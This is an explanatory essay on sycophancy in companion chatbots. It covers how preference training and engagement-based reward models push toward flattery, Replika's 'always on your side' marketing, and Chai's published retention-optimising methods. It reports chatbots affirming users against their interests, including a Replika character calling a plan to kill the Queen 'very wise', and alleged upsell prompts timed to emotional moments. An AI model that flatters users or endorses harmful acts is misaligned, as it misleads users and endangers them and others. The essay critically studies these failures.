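# Constant agreement and honesty in companion chatbots

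## What companion chatbots offer and what sycophancy is

A companion chatbot is a program that serves as a friend, partner or confidant, whether a company designed it for that role or a user has come to treat it that way. Replika, which launched in 2017, lets users name a character, choose its looks and decide whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. Character.AI and Chai let people talk with many invented characters. ChatGPT started as a general assistant, but people also confide in it. These products offer support at any hour, and users can return to the same problem as often as they like.

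Software built to be supportive has a problem when the user is wrong. Like a friend who backs someone whatever they do, it will sooner or later say something false or keep quiet about something the user needs to hear. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. It would mostly be a nuisance in a search tool, but it can do more damage in a companion because people bring it their quarrels, their health and their money worries.

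### Companions and assistants

Companions and assistants both run on large language models, which produce text in reply to text. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a paper on how people set up AI companions, distinguishes companions by their "relational purpose" and the settings that serve it. Those settings include a lasting character, voice calls and a memory of earlier conversations. The wording of the legal definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives more weight to what a product can do than to how a company advertises it. The definition covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for things like customer service or technical help.

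Users pay little attention to the advertising either. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. With both products people liked the human qualities, such as emotional resonance and replies fitted to them personally. They also liked two qualities that no human has, constant availability and "inexhaustible tolerance". The second is where agreement can creep in, since the easiest way to tolerate everything is never to object. (Everyone in the survey spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, so the findings explain the appeal to devoted users and tell us little about how common such use is.)

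Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, put the figure at 27% of internet-using adults, but it counted anyone who had recently used a language model to amuse themselves. About a fifth of that group, or roughly 5% of internet-using adults, had turned to AI for company when lonely, which is close to Pew's 4% for companionship.

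Of the 27%, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, so much of this companionship probably happens in products that weren't sold as companions. People may also start treating a chatbot as a companion without having planned to. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbot users that shares its main title with the survey, only 11.8% picked companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot, yet 51% described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner".

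### How developers train a chatbot

Developers first train a model to predict text, adjusting its internal numbers over an enormous amount of writing until it gets good at guessing what comes next. The resulting model can continue any text, but it has no consistent way of responding. It might follow a confession with comfort, a sermon or an insult, depending on what usually follows such words. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies, which teaches it to answer as an assistant or a friend would.

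Human ratings come next. People look at two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Nobody can rate every reply a chatbot will ever write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. In its usual form the reward model gives each reply a score, r, and developers fit the scores so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

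Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of the time.

In the last step, optimization, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

This last step can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over a candid one 60 times in 100. The two scores then differ by only 0.4, but the optimization favours whichever reply scores higher, so without any restraint the chatbot would end up giving the flattering reply almost every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which reduces the shift towards flattery but does not reverse it.

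Commercial systems combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. OpenAI concluded that giving extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped make one version of its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The procedure also doesn't account for what happens to users after they close the app, unless developers find a way to include it.

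### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) recounts an early account from 2021, in which the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as people who will do whatever makes someone "short-term happy", regardless of the long-term consequences. A popular later definition from Sharma and colleagues is narrower and covers only replies that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. This is easy to test, because a researcher can tell the model "I think Nice is the capital of France" and check whether it agrees.

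Most of what people tell a companion chatbot can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who found no bins in a park, left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch and asked whether that was wrong. A human answered that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". If the human was right, GPT-4o misjudged what the user did, even though it made no factual error about the park.

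To cover such cases, the researchers borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the self-image a person tries to keep up in front of others. They define social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of the user's face. A model can do this by praising the user or by failing to interfere. One user, after some bad falls and a near miss with a car while longboarding, asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o suggested strategies, while a human pointed out that the fear was normal and useful.

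*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, describes social sycophancy as general affirmation of users themselves, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. By this definition, a model can be sycophantic while contradicting the user. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it disagrees with the user but still affirms what they did.

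Researchers differ on where kindness becomes sycophancy. The 2025 paper counts "emotional validation", which it defines as reassurance and empathy without critique, as a sycophantic behaviour. By that measure, a chatbot is being sycophantic when it tells someone that it is understandable to feel anxious about an unanswered text message. The researchers compare models with human advisers and do not treat every such reply as a fault, but the category still seems too broad for assessing companion chatbots, whose users often want comfort and have not asked for a judgment.

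*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets a stricter test for sycophancy. The user must have expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model must have shifted towards it, and in doing so the model must have compromised its independent judgement or failed to correct the user when it should have. Acknowledging a feeling without either of these failures is appropriate empathy, and changing an answer because the user has supplied new evidence is also appropriate. The test therefore allows a model to validate people, by telling them that their feelings or actions make sense, without agreeing that they are right.

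### Three things to be honest about

A chatbot's honesty depends on whether its words leave the user with accurate beliefs. Those beliefs can be about different things, most obviously the world, such as whether a drug is safe with alcohol or whether a landlord may keep a deposit.

Another is the user's own conduct, where there may be no fact to look up but some answers are still better than others. A candid chatbot mentions the consequences the user has skipped over and the other person in the quarrel, and acknowledges that it has only the user's account.

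The chatbot can also mislead people about itself. It may let them believe that it is human. California's law requires the operator to give clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. The chatbot may also claim to have thoughts and feelings. "I thought about you all day" is false if the program runs only when a message arrives. "I love you" is harder to judge because there is no agreed test for feelings in software, though a company that scripts the line has no good grounds for it. Users are divided on whether AI cares about them. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 36% of the companion users agreed that AI cares about their wellbeing, while one respondent wrote that it does not, though "it is good at making me feel like it does".

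A chatbot can be honest in some of these ways but not others. It can display a notice on every screen that it is a machine, get all its facts right, and still tell a user that lying to their partner was fine.

### Accepting a person, endorsing an act

Psychotherapists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. In *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change* (1957), the American psychologist Carl Rogers argued that clients change when the therapist feels "unconditional positive regard" for them. He meant warm acceptance of every part of the client's experience, including hostile and shameful feelings, with "no conditions of acceptance". This sounds like a description of a companion that is always on the user's side.

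Constant agreement differs from the acceptance Rogers described. Rogers's therapist accepts the client as a separate person with their own feelings. Accepting that a client feels rage at a brother does not mean agreeing that the brother deserves it. Rogers contrasted this attitude with one that sorts people into their good and bad parts, which praise does as much as blame. A chatbot that tells users how right they were is therefore judging them, even if always favourably. Rogers also required the therapist to be genuine, with no façade, and described regard as something the therapist actually experiences. A program that produces warm sentences may meet neither condition.

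His model does not fully settle how a chatbot should respond, because a Rogerian therapist would often decline to judge, while people who ask a chatbot "was I wrong?" want an answer. Not giving one can mislead them. When Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies for their 2026 experiments, people often took the replies as approval.

Suppose a man lost his job two years ago and never told his partner. He leaves each morning as if for work and pays his share of the rent from savings that are nearly gone. He tells a chatbot all this and asks whether he has done anything wrong.

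One possible reply is validating and false: "You were protecting her from worry, and that's what love is. You have nothing to apologize for. I'd have done the same." It is wrong about his conduct, and the last sentence falsely implies that the chatbot has a life in which it could have faced the same choice.

Another is validating and candid: "Two years of carrying this alone sounds exhausting, and shame makes people hide things. But you have deceived her about something that affects her life too, and she is making plans based on false information. Would it be unsafe to tell her? If not, she should hear it from you before the money runs out. I can help you work out how to start."

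A third is cold and candid: "You lied to your partner for two years. That was wrong. Tell her."

The two candid replies agree about what he did, but only the warm one helps him face it. The other warm reply also treats him as someone worth caring about, but it doesn't tell him the truth. Warmth and agreement are therefore separate qualities, at least on paper, and a developer could in principle ask for warmth without agreement. Whether training can produce that combination has to be tested.

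Real sycophancy tends to be less blatant than the first reply. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports a case that is almost the mirror image, in which the user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model answered that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The approval is easy to miss because the model offered the most flattering motive available in a counsellor's language and never wrote that the user was right.

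### Engagement, satisfaction and wellbeing

A company can judge its companion chatbot by engagement, satisfaction or wellbeing. Engagement is how much people use the product, for instance how long they talk. A related measure, retention, is the share of new users who are still using it after a set number of days. Satisfaction is how much people like what they get, which a company can record with a thumbs-up or star rating. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going over longer than one conversation, including mood, relationships and day-to-day functioning. Companies can easily log engagement and satisfaction within minutes, but wellbeing takes weeks or months to show and requires asking people about their lives. Companies are therefore tempted to use engagement and satisfaction as proxies for wellbeing.

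The proxies will often be good enough, since people tend to return to things that help them. But they can fail. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of a media platform that is trying to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. In the model, what users choose in the moment differs from what they want on reflection. Some users spend long sessions on the platform and get very little from it. The platform can keep making changes that raise engagement until users abruptly quit. Whether higher engagement leaves users better or worse off depends on which feature of the content the platform changed to raise it.

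Users can be satisfied with a reply before its harm becomes clear. The man in the example would probably give the first reply a thumbs-up because it brings immediate relief, but the harm comes later, when the savings run out. Some of it also falls on his partner, who doesn't rate the replies. If the second reply works, he has a miserable evening, tells her, and perhaps needs the chatbot less afterwards. A company that judges replies by ratings and minutes of use could count that as a failure.

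There is some evidence of the same gap in real use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model to seek a relationship with its users or to avoid one. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 percentage points more than the other. This advantage shrank with repeated sessions, and after a month the researchers could detect no benefit to emotional or social health. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Character.AI users, sustained use predicted lower wellbeing about a year later, through reduced contact with other people. That evidence is weaker, since only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and people may turn to a chatbot because their friendships are already fading.

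## Replika, sold as always on the user's side

Eugenia Kuyda, a former journalist from Moscow, founded Replika after her best friend died in a car accident in 2015. Rödder (2026) writes in *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* that Kuyda began coding a chatbot to stand in for him, which gave her the idea for the app, and that her company, Luka, launched it in 2017.

Kuyda already had some reason to think that strangers would want such a thing. Years earlier, her team had tested a simple chatbot for a bank in small Russian towns, and a glass factory worker cried because nobody else talked to her that way. Kuyda told Labenz and Torenberg the story in the early 2023 podcast *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*. She had concluded that the product depended on human feelings at least as much as on the technology.

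At first, about 90% of what Replika wrote came from scripts or a stock of perhaps 100,000 prewritten replies, and a generative model produced the rest. By early 2023, Kuyda put the generative share at 90%. A company can review prewritten replies before release, but nobody can check everything a generative model might write to a user.

Luka sells Replika as "the AI companion who cares", "always here to listen and talk" and "always on your side". *What is Replika?*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, quotes the slogan. *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (Ellerton, 2026) found Luka still using it in June 2026.

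Replika users can have a basic friend for free but must pay for a romantic partner. On Apple's *Replika* page in the App Store, the developer told a reviewer that it had moved romantic role-play to the paid version because this was a change in relationship "status". In December 2026 the two paid plans cost $79.99 and $89.99 a year, and the free plan covered around 100 messages, according to the software listing *Replika AI Companion*. eSafety adds that the chatbot's mood depends on what users say, how often they write and how many gifts or coins, bought in the app, they give it, so its mood can presumably worsen when a user stays away, even though it is sold as always on the user's side.

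Luka says it has more than 42 million users. Ellerton describes these as registered users, so we can't infer much from the figure about how many people still talk to their Replika. Those who do can be very devoted. In early 2023, people who used the app on a given day sent it an average of 100 messages that day, though Kuyda said the median was a little lower because many people sent thousands a day.

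### What "on your side" promises

It is easy to check whether a chatbot is always available, but harder to check whether it is on someone's side, because that can mean serving their interests or agreeing with them. A defence lawyer serves the client's interests but will still say in private that the alibi is hopeless. A football fan thinks every decision against the team is wrong. Luka's slogan fits both meanings, and an upset user may well be hoping for agreement.

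Kuyda's explanations are mostly closer to the lawyer. She told Labenz and Torenberg that she was lonely until her twenties, when she met a few friends who accepted her for who she was, and that she wanted other people to have that experience. This resembles the acceptance that Carl Rogers asked of therapists, which doesn't require agreement. Her list of what people say after their best conversations includes feeling challenged as well as heard and loved. She also told Rödder that people need someone who "helps you make the right decisions", which a companion can only do if it sometimes tells a user that a decision is wrong.

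Other promises suggest an uncritical fan. On its help pages, Replika offers a friend with "no judgment, drama, or social anxiety". There is good reason to offer this, because someone who has just confessed to something shameful may need a listener who doesn't recoil. But users who ask whether they were wrong want a judgment.

The company also sends mixed messages about what users are talking to. Kuyda says that Replika doesn't need to pretend to be human and "tells you it's an AI". In the podcast, though, she argued that a good companion has to talk about its own feelings, because a listener who reveals nothing starts to feel like a wall. She wanted the chatbot to be able to say that it sometimes felt the same way and to describe what had helped. Such a message describes an experience the program has almost certainly never had. Chow (2025), in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*,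 reports that Replika characters also have invented backstories with families and past relationships, and keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and feelings. Users who know they are talking to software can still form false beliefs about it.

### Happiness as the goal, ratings as the measure

Kuyda wanted to measure human happiness and train all of Replika's models to increase it. She thought this would also protect users' other relationships. Happiness depends heavily on having real friends, so an app that crowded them out would score badly. In her TED talk, *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?*, Kuyda made the same case for AI whose success depends on human flourishing, not on clicks or screen time.

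She said she wasn't proud of the 100 messages a day and that Luka had never tried to raise the number. Replika acted tired after about 50 messages. Users could keep chatting, but they had to come back later to earn more experience points, the app's game-like reward. This discouraged very long sessions but also gave users a reason to return.

Happiness is much harder to measure than the number of messages. Kuyda said Luka already recorded how people felt after conversations and was building a more detailed system. Users would choose what they wanted from a conversation, such as to feel less lonely or to be challenged. Afterwards they would say whether it had worked and mark the messages that had contributed. This seems better than a plain thumbs-up, because a user who has asked for a challenge can reward the chatbot for disagreeing. But it still measures satisfaction, whereas Kuyda described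 the company's main metric as long-term emotional outcomes.

Labenz had noticed that his Replika's replies were very short, and Kuyda blamed "overfitting", meaning that Luka had trained the model too closely on its users' feedback. Users "tend to like shorter, sweeter messages", so the model learned to write them. This is a fairly harmless example of how training can turn raters' slight preference into a chatbot's strong habit. Kuyda was talking only about length, and her account doesn't show that Replika became more agreeable in the same way. But if users also preferred agreement, the same training would have rewarded it.

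### The Chail case

On Christmas morning 2021 a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow with the safety catch off, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. That month he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika character he called Sarai, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

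Chail pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. When Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him at the Central Criminal Court, he went through the conversations by date (*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, 2023). Chail joined Replika on 2 December. On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. "Absolutely I do," it replied. On 13 December he asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said no. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Sarai answered "That's very wise", according to the BBC. When he asked why, it said it knew that he was very well trained. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right.

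These replies are clearly sycophantic. The chatbot praised both Chail's stated belief about himself and his plan to kill someone. But it didn't agree with everything he said. When he told it on 11 December that he would probably die, it said it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve he told it that he would die the next day. It answered that it would never let that happen, but then agreed that they would be united in death. In the exchanges that the judge and the BBC describe, Sarai objects to Chail's death but never to the Queen's. A companion meant to care about one person might well behave like this, since its job doesn't include considering anyone else's interests.

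The chatbot also gave inconsistent answers about itself. On 18 December, when Chail suggested that it loved him only because of its programming, it told him that it was "a robot through and through". Kuyda says Replika discloses that it is an AI, and here it did, but the next day it said that their love was real.

The dates show that the chatbot can't have given Chail the idea for the attack. He told a psychiatrist that he came up with the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, partly to get close to the royal family. He searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" in September and bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he opened the app.

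The chatbot's supportive programming may still have reinforced Chail's intentions, according to Professor Blackwood, the psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail, thought he was lonely, depressed and suicidal, and so particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai after death had been quite a big motive.

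Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by 25 December, and treated his belief that he was talking to an angel through the chatbot as a delusion. But he found that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness and was not a product of it, so Chail's responsibility was still significant. He made no finding that the chatbot caused the crime. Luka was not on trial, and the judge had to assess Chail's culpability. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody with a further five years on licence, and ordered that he stay in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, until he was well enough for prison.

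There is also some evidence that the chatbot helped to end the attack. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted this. We should be cautious about his explanation, since he gave it two months later and had been seriously ill. But anyone who thinks Sarai's agreement influenced him should probably accept that its disagreement did too.

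Valentina Pitardi, a researcher at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that an AI friend always agrees and so "always reinforces what you're thinking". The record of this case is a little more mixed, but it does support her worry about isolated people, because Chail wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. A human friend who heard the same things might have called the police. Replika had not responded when the BBC published its report.

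### The update of February 2023

In early February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop using the personal data of users in Italy. The regulator was worried about emotionally vulnerable people and about children, whom the app did nothing to keep out of sexual conversations. Within days Replika stopped taking part in erotic role-play.

Kuyda told Labenz and Torenberg that "no one pressured us at all". She said that generative models had become harder to control, that Luka wanted to set a safety standard for the industry, and that an app for somebody's grandmother couldn't also be an adult product. She also pointed out that the change had cost the company some revenue. All of this may be true, but the Italian order probably influenced the timing.

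By then Luka had tolerated erotic chat for years. Kuyda said the company tried to stop it around 2018 but relented after hearing from users who had disabilities or had lost a partner. She insisted that Luka had never built features for erotic chat or advertised it. Many users disagreed and pointed to Replika's sexually suggestive adverts.

Kuyda's estimates of how many users seek romance have also varied. In the podcast she said perhaps 40% of users wanted a romantic partner. In October 2025 she told Rödder that, as far as the company knew, only a small number used Replika that way.

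Users reacted fiercely to the update, writing that the companion they loved was no longer the same. Kuyda had seen a similar but smaller reaction when Luka removed the option to choose a Replika's profile picture and got a wave of one-star reviews.

De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used the removal as a natural experiment. They found that it led users to feel that a different character had replaced their companion. Users who felt this more strongly tended to mourn more and to rate the "new" Replika lower relative to the old one. In further studies, users of AI companions said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and they mourned its loss more than that of other products. We can't tell from self-reports whether this grief matches what people feel when a person dies, but they do suggest that a company can hurt its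 users by changing a companion, even for good reasons.

Luka partly reversed course. Reuters reported on 25 March 2023 that the company was restoring erotic role-play for people who had joined before February. According to the news site OODA Loop, Luka did so after some users reported that the removal had led to mental health crises. People who joined later did not get the feature, which suggests that Luka was trying to repair existing relationships without forming more of the same kind.

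The worry about losing a companion doesn't seem to have gone away. Кулецкая (2026), in *Близость по запросу*, a Russian radio column, describes a newer study in which researchers analysed more than 1,000 Reddit discussions of Replika and surveyed 600 American users. People who found their chatbot more caring rated their own wellbeing higher, but they were also more anxious that they couldn't control the relationship. The survey doesn't show which came first, and people who are doing well may simply find their chatbot more caring. The anxiety is reasonable because Luka, which promises to be "always" on the user's side, also decides what the companion will be like after the next update.

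This makes a sycophantic companion harder to fix. If Luka trained Replika to object more often, users who had spent two years with the old version might feel that a friend had turned cold, and some might be badly hurt. The 2023 update removed sex, not agreement, so we can't be sure people would react the same way. Still, the risk seems a good reason to get the balance right before people become attached, and to warn them and go slowly if it has to change later.

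### The fine, the complaint and Replika in 2026

The Italian case ended in 2025 with a fine, which Mills (2026) puts at €5 million in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. Mills says it was for breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and links it to Replika's age checks. Kuyda told Rödder that the matter "has been resolved" and had mainly concerned simple things, such as whether the app had an age gate, which it has had since 2023.

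Rödder objected that new users have to state their age but not prove it. Kuyda replied that identity checks would force Luka to store very sensitive documents, and that most users were over 30. In early 2023, she had said that the biggest group was aged 18 to 25. The fine was about privacy law and child protection, so it doesn't settle whether Replika agrees with its users too much.

In January 2025 three American advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed a complaint about Luka with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Part of the complaint concerns advertising. The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* alleges that Luka promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research and used testimonials from people who don't exist.

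The rest concerns the design of the app, which the groups say makes users emotionally dependent. Chow describes two of their examples. In one, a Replika sends a blurred "romantic" image, and a user who taps it gets an offer to buy the premium version. In the other, the chatbot brings up the paid plan at especially emotional or sexually charged moments.

These are unproven allegations from campaigners who wanted the FTC to investigate. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. But if the account of the sales prompts is accurate, it counts against the slogan more directly than flattery does, because a friend who waits until someone is upset and then asks for money is not on their side. When Rödder suggested that charging for intimacy might tie users more closely to the app, Kuyda answered, "If it helps you feel better – why not?" Feeling better is a weaker standard than the lasting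 happiness she had set as the company's goal.

Kuyda stepped down as chief executive in 2025 and remains an adviser. In *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*, her successor, Klochko (2026), says that the company's single goal is to help people "flourish in real life", with strong relationships, better health and a sense of meaning. He wants Replika to know the people in a user's life and to nudge the user to contact them. He also says that research has repeatedly found that Replika deepens human connection, a claim that depends on the studies of loneliness and dependence discussed later. He promises to make people "just more yourself", which would have been poor guidance for Sarai, and doesn't mention what the chatbot should do when a user is wrong.

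The company has since launched Replika 2.0, a complete rebuild with video calls, lifelike avatars and a new memory system. Replika describes the product as "the AI friend to do life with" and says it is meant to complement human relationships, not replace them. According to Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026), the company also says it has limited explicit romantic content and added warnings about emotional dependence. Judging by users' forums, people still fall in love with their companions.

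## Chai, trained to lengthen conversations

Replika's founder wanted to train her models to make people happy. The rival app Chai optimized for engagement instead, and published its formulas.

William Beauchamp, a former quantitative trader, began building Chai in Cambridge, England, in 2020 and moved the company to California two years later. Users scroll through a feed of characters that other users made and can talk to each as a friend, a mentor or a figure from a story. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company got people to talk for longer and describes engagement and entertainment as "the critical property to optimise" in a social chatbot.

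The system they described ran on GPT-J, an open model that is tiny by current standards, and Chai has since moved on to other models. But the paper is still useful because companies rarely state so exactly what they want from a companion chatbot.

### What Chai counted

The result Chai cared about most was retention after 30 days:

30-day retention = new users who use the chatbot on day 30 / all new users in the group

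In a blog post about the same work, Chai Research called this its "north star metric". It is an awkward thing to measure, because each test takes a month and a bad model may drive away the people who are trying it. Chai therefore used a quicker proxy, mean conversation length:

mean conversation length = user messages in all conversations / number of conversations

Three conversations with 4, 8 and 30 user messages have a mean length of 14. The company also counted how often people pressed the button that asks for a different reply:

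retry rate = replies that users regenerated at least once / all replies

Irvine and colleagues looked at 531,044 conversations from one day in October 2022. Half of them lasted ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% ran past 500 and 0.1% past 5,000. Because a few very long conversations can shift the average for a whole test group, the researchers averaged only conversations of up to 100 messages. This was statistically sensible, but it excluded the longest conversations from the company's main proxy, and some of those probably belonged to the users who depended on their companion the most.

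### Labels without raters

Irvine and colleagues thought that paying raters to compare replies was slow and expensive, and that raters would struggle to judge how engaging a reply was. They labelled replies automatically instead, using what users did next. For a conversation with N replies:

label = 1 (engaging) for replies 1 to N − K

label = 0 (not engaging) for the last K replies

The assumption is that something in the last few replies made the user lose interest. The researchers choose K, the number of replies to blame. (The formula as printed gives one reply both labels, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

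In a conversation with six replies and K = 2, replies 1 to 4 get a 1, and replies 5 and 6 get a 0. With K = 1, only reply 6 would get a 0. In Chai's tests, K = 2 worked a little better than K = 1, and larger values didn't help.

The researchers also tried other labels. One gave a 0 to any reply the user had asked to regenerate, and another used star ratings. A third gave a reply a 1 only if the user kept talking and had not asked to regenerate it.

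These labels are crude, since people also stop talking for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as their bus arriving. But Chai had many of them. The company said in its blog post that it was serving more than 70 million replies a day, which produced about 14 million retries and 6 million endings, compared with 700,000 star ratings. Unrelated endings follow good and bad replies alike, so over millions of examples they should mostly average out. The reward model can then learn which kinds of reply tend to come shortly before people leave.

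The researchers used 50 million partial conversations. Each one stopped at a chatbot reply, so a single long conversation could appear dozens of times. Each also came with a record of what the user did next.

### Picking the best of four

Irvine and colleagues trained small language models, mostly versions of GPT-2, to predict the label from a reply and the text leading up to it. The resulting score is a probability:

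R(reply) = probability that the label is 1, given the reply and the conversation so far

Chai skipped the last step of RLHF and left the chatbot unchanged. It used best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot drafted several replies to each user message, the reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one.

Chai usually generated four drafts of each reply. Increasing the number from 4 to 16 lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but more drafts take more computing and can keep the user waiting. When the researchers added one second of delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

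Choosing among drafts can by itself change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal. Suppose half of its drafts are candid and half are flattering, and the reward model always scores the flattering ones higher. With four drafts, the user sees a candid reply only when all four are candid, which happens one time in 16. With eight drafts, it happens one time in 256.

### How a candid reply could lose

The man mentioned earlier, who hid the loss of his job from his partner for two years, tells a chatbot about it. In its first four replies, the chatbot sympathizes and asks questions. In its fifth, it tells him kindly that he has been deceiving her and should talk to her tonight. He admits that this is probably right. The chatbot wishes him luck in its sixth reply, and he puts his phone down and goes to find her.

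With K = 2, the fifth and sixth replies both get a 0. If the fifth had told him he had done nothing wrong and asked what he was most afraid of, he might have talked for another hour, in which case that reply would have got a 1.

This is only an illustration, because Irvine and colleagues did not measure agreement or wellbeing. Agreement could also make conversations shorter. People often argue with a chatbot that contradicts them, which prolongs the conversation, while a comforting reply may let someone log off and go to sleep.

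The retry label could be worse for honesty, because a user who dislikes a candid answer can press the button to get another one, and Chai would count that against the candid answer. Many retries probably have a more ordinary cause, such as a reply that made no sense in the story. Neither label can distinguish a conversation that ended because it was boring from one that ended because it had helped.

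### What the tests found

Chai tested its reward models on real users. It randomly assigned them to a chatbot with a reward model or to the same chatbot without one, then compared the lengths of their conversations, usually over a twelve-hour period. If a new reward model beat the previous best, it went into a second test, which followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. Because the assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the reward model caused the differences.

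Conversations became up to 70% longer, and 30-day retention rose by more than 30%. In their summary, the researchers wrote that the longer conversations translated into the higher retention, but the two figures come from different tests. One 30-day test compared three kinds of label with having no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
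|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Predicting retries barely lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so this difference is unlikely to be chance. Conversation length was therefore a poor guide even to retention, the commercial result it was supposed to stand in for.

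Perhaps people come back to a chatbot that rarely annoys them, and long sessions matter less. The results from star ratings fit this explanation. Reward models trained to avoid one-star or two-star replies lengthened conversations by almost 10%, while one trained to favor the top rating of four stars made no clear difference.

All of these changes are relative to a starting level that the researchers did not publish. If 10 in 100 new users would have stayed for 30 days anyway, a 30% increase means that 13 do. The paper is also unfinished, with an X in several places where a number should be.

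### The death in Belgium

In March 2023, the month the paper appeared, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* published an interview with a widow whose husband had died by suicide. He was in his thirties and had two children. He had become increasingly anxious about climate change, and for six weeks he had talked intensively with Eliza, the default character on Chai. His widow said he would still be alive without those conversations.

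Mathieu Michel, then Belgium's state secretary for digitalization, called the death a serious precedent and formed a working group to examine the EU's draft AI law. Chai started showing information beneath the chat when a user raised a potentially unsafe subject. Journalists at *Vice* found that the app could still give very harmful answers about suicide after this change. That August a campaign group complained to two Belgian authorities about Chai's age checks, its lack of transparency and its handling of personal data. The authorities opened an investigation in July 2024, after a complaint from a lawyer.

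The widow's account is a serious allegation from someone who knew him well, but it can't establish why he died. He was already in distress, and suicide rarely has a single cause. Eliza and the chatbot in the paper both ran on versions of GPT-J, but that doesn't show whether a reward model was choosing Eliza's replies or whether different replies would have saved him. His death is therefore not a proven result of engagement training.

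We can criticize the objective without relying on this case. When a user is in danger, the best reply may be one that persuades them to stop chatting and call a doctor or a relative. That reply counts as a failure under a label based on continued conversation, so a company that uses such a label needs separate protections for people in crisis.

### What Chai has said since

Chai continued to aim for retention. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* page advertises a talk on "optimizing for user retention" and reports another 30% gain from "blending" models. In a January 2025 interview with the technology podcast Latent Space, Beauchamp explained that the app might send half of a user's messages to a clever model and half to a funny one, so that the companion seems to be both. The company's *Applied Research* page ties improvements in its AI to "metrics such as monetization and engagement".

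VoiceRank's *Blurring Reality*, a summary of a podcast episode that Chai paid for, mentions a chatbot optimized for engagement that learned to end every message with a question. The account is second-hand but plausible. People feel they should answer a question, so a reply that ends with one will often get another message.

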